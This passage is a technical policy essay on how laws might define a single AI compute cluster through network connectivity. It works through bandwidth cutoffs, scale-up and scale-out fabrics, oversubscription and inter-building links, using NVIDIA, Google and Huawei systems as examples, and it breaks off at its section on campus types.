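# Network connectivity as the boundary of a single AI compute cluster

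## Why a capacity threshold needs a rule for what counts as one cluster

A compute cluster is a group of computers wired together so that they can share one job. Companies train large AI models on clusters of specialised chips, and several laws and proposals would make the owner of a very large cluster register it or report it to a government. Any such law has to define where one cluster ends and the next begins. One option is to define the boundary by the network, so that two machines belong to the same cluster if a fast enough connection joins them.

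The duty to report usually starts at a capacity threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, separates thresholds on total calculations from thresholds on processing speed. A total suits a training run, which begins and ends, while speed suits hardware, which runs one job after another. The best-known speed threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to require anyone with a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and computing power. Until the department wrote its own criteria, the threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the figure is still a useful example.

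### Three halls on one campus

Suppose a company owns a campus with three data halls, and each hall holds 40,000 H100s. The H100 is an accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI training and inference, and NVIDIA makes it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary, rate it at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. One hall therefore has a capacity of

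40,000 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 3.96 × 10^19 operations per second,

or about 40% of the threshold. The three halls together reach 1.19 × 10^20, which is over it. If the halls are three clusters, the company has nothing to report. If they are one, it must report all 120,000 chips. The hardware is the same either way.

The problem also arises when a law sets its threshold in megawatts instead of operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) equates one megawatt with roughly 1,000 H100s, which puts each hall at about 40 MW and the campus at 120 MW. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026*, a pending bill, would require annual environmental reports from AI data centers above 50 MW. The campus is well above that threshold, though each hall alone is below it. The bill covers a "group of facilities" on adjacent or "otherwise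 connected" sites but doesn't define "connected". The missing definition may matter soon. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes mandatory reporting as a live issue for the House once Democrats take control in January.

In symbols, let c_i be the capacity of machine i, let S be the set of machines that count together, and let T be the threshold. The duty applies when

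Σ c_i > T, summed over every machine i in S.

Drafters tend to focus on the threshold T and on how to measure each capacity c_i. However exact T is, the threshold remains unclear unless the law also has a clear aggregation rule, which determines S, the set of hardware that counts as one cluster.

Existing drafts use very different units. A California bill in Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting* defines a data center as a room or part of a room. Read alone, that definition makes every hall its own data center. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026* covers "any facility, campus, structure, or portion thereof", which fits one hall as well as it fits all three. The House's *No Harm Data Centers Act* (2026) does have an explicit aggregation rule, which adds up the electricity demand of all the facilities behind a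 single grid connection. That makes sense for a bill about electricity costs, but less obviously for a rule about what a set of chips can compute.

Proposals for international agreements have the same gap. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which discusses building compliance checks into AI hardware, lists "data center" among the terms whose definitions states would have to agree on, but does not define it because the definition depends on the policy's goals.

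### From the chip to the campus

The equipment nests, and a drafter could stop at any level.

- An **accelerator** is a single chip package such as an H100.
- A **server** holds several accelerators, commonly eight, along with ordinary processors and network ports. Legal texts often call it a "machine" and leave the word undefined.
- A **rack** is a cabinet of servers.
- A **data hall** is a room with rows of racks that share power and cooling.
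- A **building** contains one or more halls.
- A **campus** is a group of buildings on one site.

With eight accelerators per server, each hall in the example contains 5,000 servers. But the lower levels in the list can overlap. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 fills a whole rack with 72 tightly linked accelerators, and Scher and colleagues refer to it as a server. The effect of any rule about connections *between* machines depends on whether this rack counts as one machine or many.

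The upper levels vary even more. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* describes data centers ranging from closets to standalone structures. It gives the industry's yardstick for a "hyperscale" facility as at least 5,000 servers, at least 10,000 square feet and more than 100 MW. In the example, one hall has enough servers to meet that yardstick but not enough power, while the campus has enough of both.

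Colocation facilities make it hard to identify a cluster by its location. The owner rents out space, power and connections, and the tenants bring their own equipment. Two racks in the same hall may belong to rival companies and have no cable between them, while one tenant's machines may sit in several halls.

### Why lawmakers look at the network

A government that wants to know about large clusters mostly wants to know who could build a powerful model. The Commerce Department gave this reason in 2024, when it proposed reporting rules under the order. In the Federal Register (2024) it wrote that the government needs to know how many companies are developing such models, plan to, or "have the computing hardware necessary" to do so. (The order's term was "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose serious security risks.)

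Chips can help train the same model only if they can exchange data. In a typical large training run, each accelerator handles a share of the data or a part of the model. The accelerators then exchange results, update the model and start the next step. NVIDIA describes this work as synchronous, meaning that the chips advance together, so late data for some of them delays the rest. Without a fast network, the accelerators are many separate small computers. NVIDIA's *The Network Defines the AI Data Center* describes tens of thousands of accelerators connected by a fast network as "a single distributed computing engine". The point is sound, though NVIDIA has reason to stress it because it sells the network equipment.

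Connecting the halls in the example so that they can work together shortens the time needed to train one large model. The 2023 order also set a threshold for models, at 10^26 training operations. Running at its theoretical maximum, which no real job sustains, one hall would need about 29 days to perform that many. Three halls working together would need about 10 days. If they could not work together, they could train three such models in parallel, but each model would still take about 29 days.

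This difference is real, but smaller than the phrase "single cluster" may suggest. A hall that falls below the threshold can still train the model if its owner will wait a month, and frontier developers do wait. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use as thousands of AI chips running for multiple months, and any one of these halls could meet that description. At a threshold as high as 10^20, then, joining the halls lets the owner train a model of this size faster, but the owner could train it without joining them.

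Scher and colleagues block the waiting strategy with a far lower threshold of 16 H100s or the equivalent. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations, the limit above which their treaty would ban training. But a lower threshold makes the rule for what counts as one cluster more important, because an evader could try to split one job across many small sets of chips and claim that each is a separate cluster.

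### Bandwidth, and what a number leaves out

Bandwidth is the amount of data a connection can carry per second. A bandwidth cutoff is the rate above which a rule treats two machines as connected. The 2023 order set it at "over 100 Gbit/s", but that wording is unclear in several ways.

Network engineers usually count in bits, while makers of chips and storage often count in bytes. A byte is eight bits, so a link of 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) carries 12.5 gigabytes per second (GB/s) and takes 80 seconds to move a terabyte. Someone who mistook the unit for gigabytes would expect the transfer to take 10 seconds and would set the cutoff eight times too high.

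Data-center links generally carry data in both directions at once, so one manufacturer may count both directions and describe a link as 200 Gbit/s, while another counts one direction and describes the same link as 100 Gbit/s. A server can also have several ports, so a rule could measure the rate of each port, the total for the server, or the total between two groups of servers. An operator can often set a port to run below its maximum speed, so installed capacity can differ from configured capacity.

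These choices can decide a case. Take a server with two ports, each able to carry 100 Gbit/s in each direction, and a cutoff of "over 100 Gbit/s":

| What the rule measures | Rate | Over the cutoff? |
|---|---|---|
| One port, one direction | 100 Gbit/s | No |
| One port, both directions | 200 Gbit/s | Yes |
| Whole machine, one direction | 200 Gbit/s | Yes |
| Whole machine, one direction, with each port configured to 40 Gbit/s | 80 Gbit/s | No |

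The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is more specific. It sets the cutoff at 25 Gbit/s of total bandwidth between distinct servers, which its commentary describes as faster than internet connections outside data centers. It does not specify whether to count bandwidth in one direction or both.

Latency, the delay between sending data and its arrival, is separate from bandwidth. Light in glass fiber travels a kilometer in about five microseconds, so a signal takes roughly 500 microseconds to reach a site 100 kilometers away. Adding fibers increases bandwidth but doesn't shorten this delay. Training steps wait for data, so latency can slow training, as can jitter, which is variation in latency over time. A cutoff in Gbit/s measures neither, so two distant sites could easily pass it and still work together less well than two neighboring racks.

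### The network as a graph

Engineers group the connections in AI data centers by how far they reach. They call the switches, cables and optics that make up a network its *fabric*.

- A **scale-up fabric** is the fastest network, and joins the accelerators in one server, rack or pod so closely that they act almost as one device.
- A **scale-out fabric** joins many servers or racks within a hall or building.
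- A **scale-across link** is a high-capacity connection between buildings or sites that lets them share AI work.

NVIDIA coined the term "scale-across", according to Techzine's *Nvidia unveils Spectrum-XGS Ethernet for ‘scale-across’ data centers*. The term matters here because companies now buy equipment specifically to make separate sites work as one, and a law that counts each building separately would miss the combined cluster.

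A network test depends only on links and their speeds, not on these labels. We can draw the network as a graph, with a dot for every machine and switch and a line for every link, marked with the link's speed. We then erase every line whose speed doesn't exceed the cutoff. Each group of dots that remain joined, directly or through other dots, is one cluster. Two machines in the same group are *transitively connected*, even if no cable runs directly between them.

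Suppose that the network inside each of the three halls, A, B and C, easily passes a cutoff of 100 Gbit/s. A 400 Gbit/s link connects A to B and another connects B to C, but no link runs directly from A to C. All three halls form one island, so the company must report 120,000 chips. If the link between B and C carried only 80 Gbit/s, hall C would no longer be part of the island. A and B together would have a capacity of about 7.9 × 10^19 operations per second, which is under the threshold, so the company would not have to report any part of the campus.

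The speed of a single link may be a poor guide to how well the halls can cooperate. Suppose that 100 links of 80 Gbit/s each run between B and C. The test, applied to each link separately, excludes all of them, although together they carry 8,000 Gbit/s, twenty times as much as the 400 Gbit/s link that would have passed. The total data rate of all the links that cross a proposed boundary is its *cut bandwidth*. This is a better guide to whether two halls can share a job, but a rule that uses it must first specify which boundary to measure.

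### Other places to draw the line

Lawmakers can also define a cluster without measuring a network. A fence-line test counts everything on one site or on neighboring sites, while an ownership test counts everything that one company and its affiliates own or control. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt construction of AI data centers, requires both common ownership or control and a shared or connected site. A joint-use test counts machines that work on the same jobs. Scher and colleagues include machines "networked to perform workloads together" as well as those that are close together or pass their bandwidth cutoff.

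The choice of rule depends partly on whom the law is meant to regulate. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes duties for the companies that supply computing power, so it puts the legal entity ahead of the physical data center. A fence-line test counts the three halls as one cluster even if the company cuts every cable between them. An ownership test gives the same answer until the company sells a hall, and a joint-use test can give a different answer each time the company starts a new job.

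## The networks inside a data hall

A data hall contains several networks, and their speeds differ so much that the same room can count as one cluster or as several thousand, depending on where a law sets its bandwidth cutoff. The scale-up fabric connects each accelerator to nearby chips, and the scale-out fabric connects it to the rest of the hall. Slower, more ordinary networks run alongside both.

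### The scale-up fabric

Each accelerator holds its share of the model in its own memory. On an ordinary network, a chip that needs data from another chip's memory has to wait while software on one server packs the data into a message and software on another unpacks it. A scale-up fabric removes most of those steps by letting a chip read or write another chip's memory directly, by address. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes a system of 384 Huawei accelerators in which each chip has copying engines that can read from or write to any other chip's memory. Baldock (2026), in *Huawei unveils new UnifiedBus computing architecture for SuperPoDs and clusters*, reports Huawei's claim that its scale-up fabric, UnifiedBus, cuts a round trip from 7 microseconds to 2.

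NVIDIA's scale-up fabric is NVLink. In the H100 servers of the earlier example it joins eight accelerators. In NVIDIA's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, it joins 72 through switches that link every pair, and NVIDIA says that customers can use all 72 as "a single high-performance accelerator". The specifications that NVIDIA publishes for the rack give 3 terabytes per second (TB/s) per accelerator. That counts both directions, so the rate in one direction is

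3 TB/s ÷ 2 × 8 bits per byte = 12 Tbit/s = 12,000 Gbit/s.

NVIDIA originally announced 3.6 TB/s. Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, reported that the company had quietly edited the specifications. NVIDIA's NVLink page still lists the old number, marked as preliminary. A law that relied on rated speeds would have to name the document and its date. Here the difference would matter only if the cutoff were very high, since both figures are more than a hundred times the 100 Gbit/s in the 2023 order.

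Google builds much larger scale-up fabrics for its own accelerators, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes a "superpod" of 9,600 TPU 8t chips, the version for training. The chips form a three-dimensional torus, a grid whose edges wrap around. Each chip has links only to its neighbors, so most pairs of chips are connected only transitively, through the chips in between. In a grid of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, the longest trip takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps, because the wraparound means that data never has to cross more than half of any dimension. Google's TPU 8i, mainly for running finished models, has a different layout that joins up to 1,152 chips and needs at most seven steps.

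Huawei's current system is the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, for which it lists 1.68 TB/s per NPU across both directions, or 6,720 Gbit/s in one. Its size is unclear. The product specifications list 64 or 1,024 NPUs, but Huawei (2026) said at the product's international launch that it scales to 8,192.

The older CloudMatrix384 is smaller, but Huawei has published far more about it. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that the bandwidth between servers is within 3% of the bandwidth inside one, so a program loses little bandwidth when it runs across several servers. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports Huawei's count of more than 1,000 deployed systems based on the same generation of chip.

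### The scale-out fabric

Data leaves the scale-up fabric through a network card. The Vera Rubin rack uses the ConnectX-9, which Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* puts at 1,600 Gbit/s per accelerator. Such cards support remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a card copy data into another server's memory without involving that server's main processor. Scale-up fabrics also provide direct access to distant memory, but RDMA is slower and requires software to set up each transfer with the card.

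The two dominant standards are InfiniBand and Ethernet. InfiniBand comes from supercomputing and has RDMA built in. Ethernet, the standard for most ordinary networks, needs an addition called RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE). *Enhancing Cluster Resilience* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a paper on diagnosing faults, states that AI servers typically need InfiniBand or RoCE and do not usually use "classic Ethernet protocols". This distinction is useful to engineers but would be awkward in a statute, because RoCE runs on Ethernet. NVIDIA sells both InfiniBand and Ethernet switches for the same Vera Rubin rack.

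#### Leaves and spines

No switch has enough ports for a whole hall, so engineers arrange switches in tiers. *Leaf* switches connect to the accelerators' network cards, and *spine* switches connect the leaves to each other. Suppose that every switch has 64 ports of 400 Gbit/s. Each leaf uses 32 ports for accelerators and 32 for spines. Each spine has one link to every leaf, so there can be 64 leaves, and the network holds

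64 leaves × 32 accelerators = 2,048 accelerators.

A third tier of switches raises the limit to 65,536, enough for the 40,000 in one hall of the earlier example. Engineers call this layout a *fat tree*, a kind of Clos network, because its total capacity does not shrink toward the top.

Switches with more ports reduce the number of tiers a network needs. Google's scale-out fabric, the Virgo Network, connects 134,000 TPU 8t chips with two tiers. In the simple layout above, connecting that many chips with two tiers would require switches with about 520 ports each.

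An inspector can't tell from the layout alone which fabric they have found. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* describes a *scale-up* fabric with two tiers of switches. Each of the system's 48 servers contains seven switch chips, and each chip has 16 links to a second tier in separate racks. Someone who saw the cabling without the specifications could easily mistake this fabric for an ordinary leaf-and-spine network.

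#### Oversubscription

An operator can save money by giving each leaf fewer ports toward the spines than toward the accelerators. The ratio between the two is the leaf's *oversubscription*. With the same 64-port switches, three possible designs are:

| Ports to accelerators | Ports to spines | Oversubscription | Rate per accelerator if all send beyond the leaf at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 1:1 | 400 Gbit/s |
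| 48 | 16 | 3:1 | 133 Gbit/s |
| 56 | 8 | 7:1 | 57 Gbit/s |

In the 7:1 design, 56 accelerators can send 22,400 Gbit/s into the leaf, but the leaf can pass only 3,200 Gbit/s upward. Every link runs at 400 Gbit/s, so a test that checks each link against a cutoff of 100 Gbit/s would treat the whole network as a single cluster, even though each accelerator may get only 57 Gbit/s when all 56 are sending. If only eight are sending, each can use the full 400 Gbit/s.

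In synchronous training, many chips send data at about the same time, so the rate under full load is usually the more informative one. Builders of large training networks therefore try to avoid oversubscription. Google describes Virgo as "non-blocking", meaning the upper tier can carry everything the chips send into it. Heavy oversubscription between two groups of machines, which shows up as low cut bandwidth, suggests that the builder did not expect the groups to work closely together.

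#### Rails and planes

Many halls use a *rail* layout. The first accelerator in every server connects to one set of switches, the second accelerator to another set, and so on. The H100 hall, with 5,000 servers of eight accelerators, would have eight rails of 5,000 accelerators each. To reach an accelerator on a different rail, data can first cross NVLink to the accelerator in its own server that is on that rail, then travel along the rail. Some designs therefore leave out the switches that would join the rails.

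A law that traced only the InfiniBand or Ethernet links between accelerators would count a hall without those switches as eight clusters, each with about 5 × 10^18 operations per second, although all 40,000 chips can work on one model. Counting NVLink as a link too, or treating each server as a single node in the graph, would correctly make the hall one cluster. Rails can also make a network larger. Huawei says in a press release, *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (newswit, 2026), that a two-tier Clos network can join 512,000 of its NPUs and that adding a multi-rail layout raises this to one million.

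That Clos network has four *planes*, which are parallel networks that each connect to the chips separately. Google's Virgo is also multi-planar. Planes make a fabric more resilient and let switches offer more ports at lower speeds, but they also make it more important whether a rule measures bandwidth per port or per machine. If an accelerator's 400 Gbit/s of scale-out bandwidth is divided into four 100 Gbit/s links, the hall would count as separate servers under a link-by-link reading of the 2023 order, even if the operator wasn't trying to avoid the law.

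### How much slower the scale-out fabric is

All the rates below are per accelerator and in one direction.

| System | Accelerators in one scale-up fabric | Scale-up, Gbit/s | Scale-out, Gbit/s | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 server | 8 | 3,600 | 400 | 9 times |
| NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 7,200 | 800 | 9 times |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 12,000 | 1,600 | 7.5 times |
| Google TPU 8t | 9,600 | 9,600 or 19,200 | 350 or 700 | about 27 times |
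| Huawei Atlas 950 | up to 8,192 | 6,720 | not in the specifications | – |

The H100's scale-out rate assumes one 400 Gbit/s port per accelerator, a common arrangement. The figures for the GB300, NVIDIA's previous rack generation, come from StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*.

NVIDIA's specifications for Vera Rubin now imply 1,800 Gbit/s of networking per accelerator, up from 1,600. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, a Hungarian report on the revision, shows that the rack's networking total rose from 28.8 to 32.4 TB/s while the NVLink figure fell. The extra 200 Gbit/s probably comes from a second kind of card. WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* describes an 800 Gbit/s BlueField unit in each tray of four accelerators, or 200 Gbit/s per accelerator. That card mainly serves storage and management, so it is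 not included in the table.

Google's numbers need more inference. The company says only that the TPU 8t has twice the scale-up bandwidth of its predecessor. AlgeriaTech gives 19.2 Tbit/s for the TPU 8i, also a doubling, without saying whether this counts one direction or both. For scale-out, Google gives Virgo's *bisection bandwidth*, the cut bandwidth between two equal halves of the fabric, as 47 petabits per second. With 67,000 chips on each side, that is

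47 × 10^15 ÷ 67,000 ≈ 700 Gbit/s per chip,

or 350 if Google counted both directions. The drop is about 27 times as long as both sources counted the same way.

The trade press also confuses bits and bytes. StorageReview gives the ConnectX-9's speed as 1.6 *terabytes* per second, and Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* gives Virgo's 47 petabits as 47 petabytes. Both figures are eight times the correct value. Because NVIDIA's NVLink is about eight times as fast as its scale-out network, an official who relied on StorageReview's figure would conclude that the two are about equally fast in Vera Rubin.

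### One hall, two sets of clusters

The H100 hall counts as 5,000 clusters of eight chips if the boundary is the scale-up fabric, or as one cluster of 40,000 chips if it is the scale-out fabric. With the same number of Rubin accelerators, the hall would count as about 556 scale-up clusters, one per rack.

The choice of boundary therefore also determines which capacity thresholds make sense. NVIDIA gives the Vera Rubin rack 288 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, about 0.3% of the 10^20 threshold in the 2023 order. If each rack counted as its own cluster, an operator could fill many buildings with these racks without owning a reportable cluster. With the boundary at the scale-out fabric, 40,000 Rubin accelerators would reach 1.6 × 10^20 and have to be reported. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a much lower threshold, equivalent to 16 H100s, which would cover every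 rack under either boundary because one rack has about 18 times that capacity.

The cutoff of 100 Gbit/s is below the total scale-out rate of every system in the table that has one, so it puts the boundary at the scale-out fabric or beyond. To put the boundary around each rack or pod, a drafter would need a cutoff between the scale-out rate and the rate within the rack or pod. At present, 2,000 Gbit/s would work for all of NVIDIA's systems and probably for Google's. It might not work for long, because NVIDIA's scale-out rate has doubled with each generation in the table, from 400 to 800 to 1,600 Gbit/s. Another doubling, to 3,200 Gbit/s, would exceed the cutoff, and the racks in a new hall would then count as one cluster under the same law.

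The scale-out fabric is the better boundary for finding out who could train a very large model. Developers build it so that many racks or pods can share a job, and Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* says the company derived Virgo's bandwidth targets from the needs of training models with trillions of parameters. How much bandwidth such a job needs is a separate question, but "5,000 clusters of eight chips" is clearly a poor description of a hall that its owner designed to train one model.

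Defining a cluster by its scale-out network can also include too many chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Google will run NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks on Virgo too. The NVIDIA accelerators and TPUs would then count as one cluster, although developers rarely split one training run between such different chips.

### Larger scale-up domains and movable links

A *scale-up domain* is the set of accelerators that share one scale-up fabric. For years, each domain was a single server. NVIDIA's domains have since grown from eight accelerators to 72, and Tom's Hardware puts the current maximum at 576. The larger systems from Google and Huawei are too big for a single rack. Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* describes the full 8,192-chip version as 160 cabinets on about 1,000 square meters of floor. World-Energy quotes Huawei's chairman as saying that UnifiedBus links can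 run more than 200 meters, which is long enough to cross most halls.

At that size, the scale-up and scale-out boundaries may enclose the same room. Huawei calls a SuperPoD "a single logical machine, made up of multiple physical machines", which makes it harder to interpret a law about connections between machines. Some caution about the largest numbers is reasonable, because Huawei announced 15,488 NPUs for the Atlas 960 SuperPoD, but the Atlas 960E, launched in September 2026, scales to 4,096.

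Even the full Atlas 950 would stay below a threshold of 10^20 operations per second. Scaling up Huawei's figures for one cabinet gives about 4 × 10^18 operations per second for all 8,192 chips in 16-bit arithmetic. A TPU 8t superpod reaches 1.2 × 10^20, but in 4-bit arithmetic, which is much faster, so the two figures are not comparable. If a law let operators or officials choose the precision, that choice could matter more than where the law drew the cluster's boundary.

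Scale-up and scale-out technologies are also converging. Huawei offers either RoCE or UnifiedBus to connect one Atlas 960E SuperPoD to another, so the same protocol can serve as both scale-up and scale-out fabric. It would be hard to locate the edge of such a system using a rule that names protocols, but a bandwidth test could still work if bandwidth drops between SuperPoDs.

Optical circuit switches cause a different difficulty because they let an operator rearrange the links. An ordinary switch reads the address on each packet and forwards it, while an optical circuit switch steers light from one fiber into another, often with tiny mirrors, and keeps that path until the operator changes it. ServeTheHome's coverage of Hot Chips 2026, a processor design conference, describes how Google uses these switches to assemble the 9,600-chip superpod. Google can divide the superpod into slices of any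 size or shape and replace a failed chip with a spare without moving a cable.

If Google divided a superpod into two slices of 4,800 chips with no light path between them, they would be two clusters under a scale-up boundary. An hour later, an operator could make them one cluster by sending a command that moves the mirrors. The law would have to specify whether "connected" refers to the paths in use or to all the paths that the installed equipment could provide. Counting every possible path gives a stable answer and suits a law concerned with what the owner *could* train, but it would also combine slices that the operator has a good reason to keep apart.

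The problem is smaller for a cutoff set at the level of the scale-out fabric. Both slices also have links to Virgo, so a cutoff of 100 Gbit/s, applied to each machine's total bandwidth, would count them together however the optical switch's mirrors are set. Optical switching changes the result only when two groups have no other fast connection. Applying the cutoff would then require a record of the switch settings over time as well as a cabling diagram.

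### Storage and management networks

The same machines also connect to networks that were not built for training traffic. In CloudMatrix384, one such network carries traffic for monitoring, scheduling, file storage and outside services. It connects to each server through a card attached to an ordinary processor, whereas the scale-out network connects directly to the accelerators. Google's TPU 8t racks also connect to an older network called Jupiter for storage and other computing services. Most servers also have a slow management port, often about 1 Gbit/s, that lets staff restart a machine or read its temperature remotely.

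A management port of that speed falls below any cutoff discussed so far, but a modern storage network may not. The BlueField card in a Vera Rubin tray runs at 800 Gbit/s, eight times the cutoff in the 2023 order. If two halls had entirely separate scale-out fabrics but read training data from the same storage system through such cards, a legal test that included every kind of link would treat them as one cluster, even though they shared only storage. Each hall would have a fast path to the storage switches and therefore to the other hall.

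Exempting storage networks would avoid this result, but the exemption would have to depend on more than a network's name. The BlueField card's 200 Gbit/s per accelerator is half the scale-out rate in the H100 example, so an operator could send some training traffic over the storage network, although other traffic and oversubscription might slow it down. Google has already used a general-purpose network for training. Its TPUs relied on the company's overall data center network before Virgo, according to ServeTheHome. Huawei's engineers plan to merge CloudMatrix's scale-out network with the one that carries storage and management traffic.

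## Links between halls, buildings and campuses

A scale-out fabric can end at its hall or continue into the next building. The switches work the same way in both cases, but links between buildings are longer, so they cost more and add delay. Most operators therefore build fewer of them. Some provide about a quarter as much capacity between buildings as within them, and others less than a hundredth. That ratio largely determines whether a campus works as one large computer or as several.

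### Fiber, distance and delay

Copper cables can carry these data rates for only a few meters, so most links beyond a rack use light in glass fiber. At each end, a plug-in transceiver (engineers usually call it an "optic") converts electrical signals to light and back. Common optics reach 500 meters, 2 kilometers or 10 kilometers, and those with longer reach generally cost more and use more power.

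On a campus, the fibers run between buildings through buried pipes called ducts. Adding ducts can be a large job. Converge Digest reports that Meta emptied five neighboring data centers, dug new fiber trenches and quadrupled network capacity to make room for a cluster of 129,000 H100s.

Over tens of kilometers, fiber is too scarce for every link to have its own pair, so operators use *wavelength multiplexing*, which sends many signals through one fiber as slightly different colors of light. With 32 colors at 800 Gbit/s each, one pair carries 25.6 Tbit/s. Optics for these distances are usually "coherent", meaning they encode data in the light's phase and polarization as well as its brightness. Meta chooses among several types of fiber and optics to connect AI clusters 3 to 100 kilometers apart, according to ZenML's *Scaling Network Infrastructure to Support AI Workload Growth at Hyperscale*.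 For longer routes, Cisco's *Data Center Networking for the AI Era* (2026) lists coherent optics that reach more than 1,000 kilometers.

Some companies also build a dedicated network for AI traffic between regions. Microsoft connects its Fairwater sites in Georgia and Wisconsin through a wide-area network that it calls an AI WAN. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says that some of the fiber was newly laid for this network and some had been acquired years earlier. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, put the network's bandwidth at up to 400 Tbit/s in a 2025 keynote quoted in *Multicluster training*.

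The table gives the delay from the fiber alone, at five microseconds per kilometer.

| Connection | Distance | One-way delay | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ducts between neighboring halls | up to 500 m | up to 2.5 µs | 800 Gbit/s per link |
| Ducts across a campus | up to 2 km | up to 10 µs | 800 Gbit/s per link |
| Multiplexed fiber between nearby sites | 3–100 km | 15–500 µs | about 25 Tbit/s per fiber pair |
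| Dedicated network between regions | 1,000 km or more | 5,000 µs or more | up to 400 Tbit/s in total (Microsoft) |

These delays matter because a modern fabric is so fast. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues) describes the network that OpenAI and Microsoft use in their largest training clusters. A tiny message took 5.1 microseconds to reach a server on the same leaf switch and 6.5 microseconds to reach one on another leaf, through two more switches. Adding two kilometers of fiber would more than double the longer time, and adding a thousand kilometers would multiply it by more than 700.

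An operator can connect the fabrics of several buildings by adding another tier of switches above the spines, often called a *super spine*. The switches add little delay. Araujo and colleagues measured that the two extra switches add about as much delay as 300 meters of fiber. The number of links from each building to the new tier matters much more, because it determines the capacity between buildings.

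### Equipment for scale-across links

Several manufacturers now sell switches and routers specifically for joining AI data centers. NVIDIA launched Spectrum-XGS in August 2025, and Cisco followed that October with its P200 chip and 8223 routers. TechTarget names Alibaba and Microsoft among Cisco's first customers. Broadcom's competing chip is the Jericho4.

Long links need different switches mainly because of buffers, the memory in which a switch holds data that it can't yet forward. On many AI networks, a switch whose buffer is filling up tells the sender to pause. Over a long link the sender learns of this late, and data that is already in the fiber keeps arriving. The switch needs room for everything that can arrive during one round trip. For a single 800 Gbit/s link of 100 kilometers, that is

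800 × 10^9 bits per second × 0.001 seconds = 8 × 10^8 bits, or 100 megabytes.

A one-kilometer link needs only one megabyte of buffer. Switch chips for use inside a hall typically have 100 to 200 megabytes across all their ports, so one or two much longer links could use it all.

Cisco adds much more memory to the switch. Its *Networking for the agentic era* describes a P200 switch with 64 ports of 800 Gbit/s, deep buffers and built-in encryption. The encryption is useful because the fiber leaves the operator's property. However, ZK Research's *Cisco’s 51.2T Silicon One P200 chip brings scale-across to distributed AI* notes that network engineers have avoided deep buffers for AI because data that waits in a long queue arrives late and at irregular intervals. NVIDIA relies more on adjusting each sender's rate to the distance. OpenAI and Microsoft took a third approach with MRC, the protocol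 that Araujo and colleagues describe. MRC turns off the pause mechanism, lets switches drop data when they are full, and quickly resends what was lost.

Whether an AI job slows down when it runs across several data centers depends on how often its distant parts have to wait for each other and how much network capacity the operator buys. Better routers can prevent lost data and long queues, but they can't reduce the time light takes to travel between sites. Techzine's *Cisco scales up Silicon One offering with P200 for scale across workloads* reports that the P200 router lets jobs run across several data centers "without any loss of performance", a marketing claim that goes further than the engineering supports.

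A 64-port router that devotes half its ports to long-distance links can send 25.6 Tbit/s out of the site. Providing 400 Tbit/s would take 16 such routers at each end, a modest purchase for a company buying 100,000 accelerators. Matching the full bandwidth of one large hall would take hundreds of routers.

### Three kinds of campus

The hall in the earlier example has 40,000 H100s with 400 Gbit/s of scale-out bandwidth each, or 16 petabits per second (Pbit/s) in total. One petabit is 1,000 terabits. The table shows how much bandwidth each accelerator would get with four sizes of connection if all 40,000 sent data out of the hall at once.

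| Capacity out of the hall | Links of 800 Gbit/s | Rate per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| 16 Pbit/s (no oversubscription) | 20,000 | 400 Gbit/s |
| 3.6 Pbit/s (4.5:1) | about 4,400 | 89 Gbit/s |
| 1 Pbit/s (16:1) | 1,250 | 25 Gbit/s |
| 0.4 Pbit/s (40:1) | 500 | 10 Gbit/s |

Every link in the table runs at 800 Gbit/s, so only cut bandwidth distinguishes the four halls. We can sort campuses into three kinds by their cut bandwidth and how the operator has arranged the switches. In a *flat* campus, one fabric covers several buildings. In a *joined* campus, each building has its own fabric, and less capacity runs between buildings. In a *fence-only* campus, the buildings share a site and ordinary networking.

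#### Flat campuses

A campus is flat if accelerators in different buildings connect through the same tiers of switches as accelerators in the same building, with no extra oversubscription between buildings. An operator can then place a job on any free machines without worrying much about which building they are in.

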